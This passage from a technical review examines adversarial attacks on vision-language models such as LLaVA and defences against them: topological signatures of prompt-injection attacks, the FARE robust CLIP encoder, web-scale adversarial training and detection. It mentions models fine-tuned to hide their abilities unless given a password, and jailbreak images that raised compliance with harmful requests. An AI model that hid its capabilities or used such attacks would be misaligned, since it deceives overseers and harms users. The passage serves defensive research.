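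In all six models, the components of attacked samples merged at larger thresholds, so the points were more spread out. Attacked samples also had fewer loops in five models, and the loops they had lasted longer. Fay and colleagues call this topological compression, because a few large structures replace many small ones. However, in Llama 3 70B, the difference in the number of loops changed direction between layers, and in two smaller models one of the differences reversed at layer 32. Fay and colleagues report similar results for two models they had fine-tuned to hide their abilities unless the prompt contained a password.

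A simple classifier using these statistics separated clean samples from attacked ones perfectly, but it judged thousands of inputs of the same kind at a time. A service has to judge each input separately, and a standard linear method could already do that. In Mistral 7B, it classified single hidden vectors with 99.5% accuracy at the first layer and 100% at the four later layers tested. Fay and colleagues therefore present the topology more as a way to understand how clean and attacked inputs differ than as a detector.

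They also built a cloud of points for each input. Each point represented one coordinate of the hidden vector and was placed according to that coordinate's values in two consecutive layers. In Mistral 7B, the clouds of attacked inputs were simpler than those of clean inputs in the early layers but more complex in the later ones. In the middle layers, vectors around attacks that the model obeyed or ignored were more dispersed than those around clean inputs, while vectors around attacks it refused were less dispersed, so there may be no single shape that marks an input as attacked.

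All these attacks used text. Hidden instructions add content to an input, and more varied content alone could spread the vectors out. A perturbed photograph keeps its visible content, so these results give little reason to expect image attacks to produce the same shape.

### Training an encoder to keep embeddings in place

A more direct defence is to make the vision encoder less sensitive to small changes. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, proposed a method called FARE, which fine-tunes CLIP's image encoder on photographs without labels. Let f₀ be the original encoder, which stays fixed, and f the copy being trained. The loss for an image x is

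L = max ‖f(x + δ) − f₀(x)‖² over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Each training step searches for the perturbation that moves the embedding furthest from its original position, then adjusts f to bring the embedding back. If the loss for an image is r², every perturbation within the budget leaves the embedding within a distance r of the original, so an attacker can't reach a target further away. In the linear approximation, a small r keeps the attacker's largest gain small in every target direction. However, the training search only approximates the maximum, so r is an estimate, and some perturbations may move the embedding further.

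The maximum includes the unperturbed image, so training also keeps clean embeddings near their original positions. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that moving an embedding of length ℓ by a distance r changes its cosine similarity to any text by at most 2r/ℓ. For a length of 10 and a distance of 0.5, the change is at most 0.1. Developers can therefore replace LLaVA's encoder with the fine-tuned one without retraining the projector or the language model. The fine-tuning took about 0.2% of the computation needed to train CLIP.

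An earlier method, TeCoA, fine-tunes CLIP to classify perturbed ImageNet photographs correctly, but its training loss has no term that keeps other embeddings from changing. The table compares the encoders when each is used in LLaVA-1.5 7B. The scores average two captioning tests and two question-answering tests, and the last column covers 150 attempts to make the model write an exact sentence.

| Encoder | Score on clean images | Score under attack, 4/255 | Targeted attack success, 4/255 |
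|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.2 | 1.0 | 100% |
| FARE, trained with a budget of 2/255 | 71.1 | 20.1 | 2% |
| FARE, trained with a budget of 4/255 | 65.0 | 26.3 | 0% |
| TeCoA, trained with a budget of 4/255 | 55.2 | 24.0 | 0% |

Robust encoders stopped nearly all the targeted attacks, although they lost much of their accuracy under untargeted ones. It is easier to stop an attacker from forcing one exact sentence than to keep every description correct. On clean images, accuracy fell most on questions about written words, from 37.1% to 27.6% with the more robust version of FARE.

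### Does staying close to CLIP limit robustness?

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, argue that it does. They took encoders that other researchers had trained from scratch on perturbed images paired with captions from a web-scale collection, and trained LLaVA to work with each one. These encoders didn't have to reproduce CLIP's embeddings.

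The table gives average scores on clean images and under a strong untargeted attack with a budget of 8/255. The caption scores come from two datasets and can exceed 100, and the question scores are percentages averaged over four datasets. All the robust encoders were trained with a budget of 4/255.

| Encoder | Images used for adversarial training | Captions | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | None | 100.3 → 1.1 | 54.6 → 0 |
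| FARE | ImageNet | 87.6 → 13.0 | 48.5 → 14.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 54.3 → 7.3 | 36.6 → 10.1 |
| AdvXL-G | Web images with captions, then ImageNet | 85.7 → 34.4 | 45.8 → 22.4 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | Web images with captions | 96.1 → 41.6 | 51.9 → 25.9 |

AdvXLCLIP-L was much more robust than FARE and also lost less accuracy on clean images. It lost 4.2 points on captions and 2.7 on questions, compared with 12.8 and 6.0 for FARE. A larger version scored 100.0 on clean captions, almost the same as the original CLIP. But adversarial training on a web-scale collection needs far more computation than FARE's short fine-tuning.

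The comparison is good evidence for this kind of pretraining, but it doesn't isolate the effect of staying close to CLIP, because FARE and AdvXLCLIP-L also differ in the amount of data and the use of captions. ViT-B/16 wasn't constrained to stay close to CLIP and did worse than FARE, but it is also a smaller network. A fair test would train two encoders on the same web images and require only one to stay close to CLIP.

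Malik and colleagues also conclude that large-scale training without captions is not enough. Their evidence is ViT-B/16, which was not trained at large scale, so no encoder in the table tests the claim. AdvXLCLIP-L's lead over AdvXL-G is more informative, because it suggests that further training on ImageNet labels undoes some of the benefit of captions.

Another of their experiments suggests that a robust encoder can share much of CLIP's structure without matching its coordinates. They fitted a linear map from each robust encoder's vectors to CLIP's embeddings, then classified perturbed images in CLIP's space. The web-scale encoders remained robust there at a budget of 1/255. FARE also requires each embedding to keep its original coordinates. If this constraint does limit robustness, the limit may come from the need to avoid retraining the projector.

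### Adversarial training of the whole model

Malik and colleagues then trained LLaVA itself on perturbed images, changing the projector and the language model but not the encoder. With AdvXLCLIP-L, this raised the scores under the strong attack from 41.6 to 43.5 on captions and from 25.9 to 30.2 on questions. Scores on clean images fell to 92.1 on captions and 49.4 on questions.

With the original CLIP encoder, the same training lowered the clean caption score from 100.3 to 54.8, and the scores under the strong attack remained at zero. If a small perturbation can move the visual tokens almost anywhere, the language model has no reliable information to learn from. Changing the robust encoder during this stage lowered the caption score under attack from 43.5 to 35.1.

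After the projector, the average cosine similarity between the visual features of attacked and clean images was 0.53 with the original CLIP and about 0.95 with the robust encoder and adversarial training.

With the original encoder, adding random noise to images also moved the features of attacked images much more than those of clean images, and it raised the attacked features' similarity to the clean ones from 0.53 to 0.71. Noise alone restored the model's accuracy under attack to a level comparable with robust models, even when the attacker prepared for noise. Malik and colleagues warn that noise doesn't protect against attackers who can adapt fully to the defence.

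With the robust model, noise moved clean and attacked features by similar amounts. A robust encoder may therefore remove the differences that a detector uses, so adding a detector to one could help less than either defence does alone.

### Targeted images from other models

Both encoder studies tested targeted attacks in which the attacker had full access to the model. Malik and colleagues found that FARE partially resisted attacks at a budget of 4/255, but most attacks succeeded at 8/255. Models with AdvXLCLIP-L suppressed the attacks at both budgets. The attacks' zero success rate against FARE in the 2024 tests therefore seems to depend on the attacker staying within the budget used in training.

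These results don't cover feature-alignment attacks such as IAU-FOA, which used a perturbation budget of 16/255. The closest evidence is a transfer test in which Schlarmann and colleagues computed untargeted adversarial images on another vision-language model with the original CLIP encoder, then showed them to LLaVA. LLaVA's caption score was 25.5 with the original encoder and 108.8 with FARE. This is encouraging, but the attack used only the original CLIP, and a real attacker could also use the robust encoders as surrogates because they are public.

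There is also some evidence that protection can extend to perturbations larger than those used in training. Schlarmann and colleagues used full access to each model to compute jailbreak images with perturbations of up to 16/255. Given these images, LLaVA complied with 24 of 40 harmful requests when it used the original encoder and 15 when it used FARE. With FARE and an unperturbed image, it complied with 13. They call this test preliminary because stronger jailbreak attacks may exist.

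GeoDetect's main results likewise concern untargeted attacks. Feature alignment may be harder to detect, because its target is a real photograph, whose embedding lies among clean ones. The closer the match, the less unusual the altered image's embedding should be. An illusion or hub aimed at text might be easier to detect, because it brings an image much closer to captions than ordinary images are. On commercial models, the altered image matches the target photograph only partially, so its embedding in the company's own encoder might still be unusual, but confirming this would require a test on that encoder.
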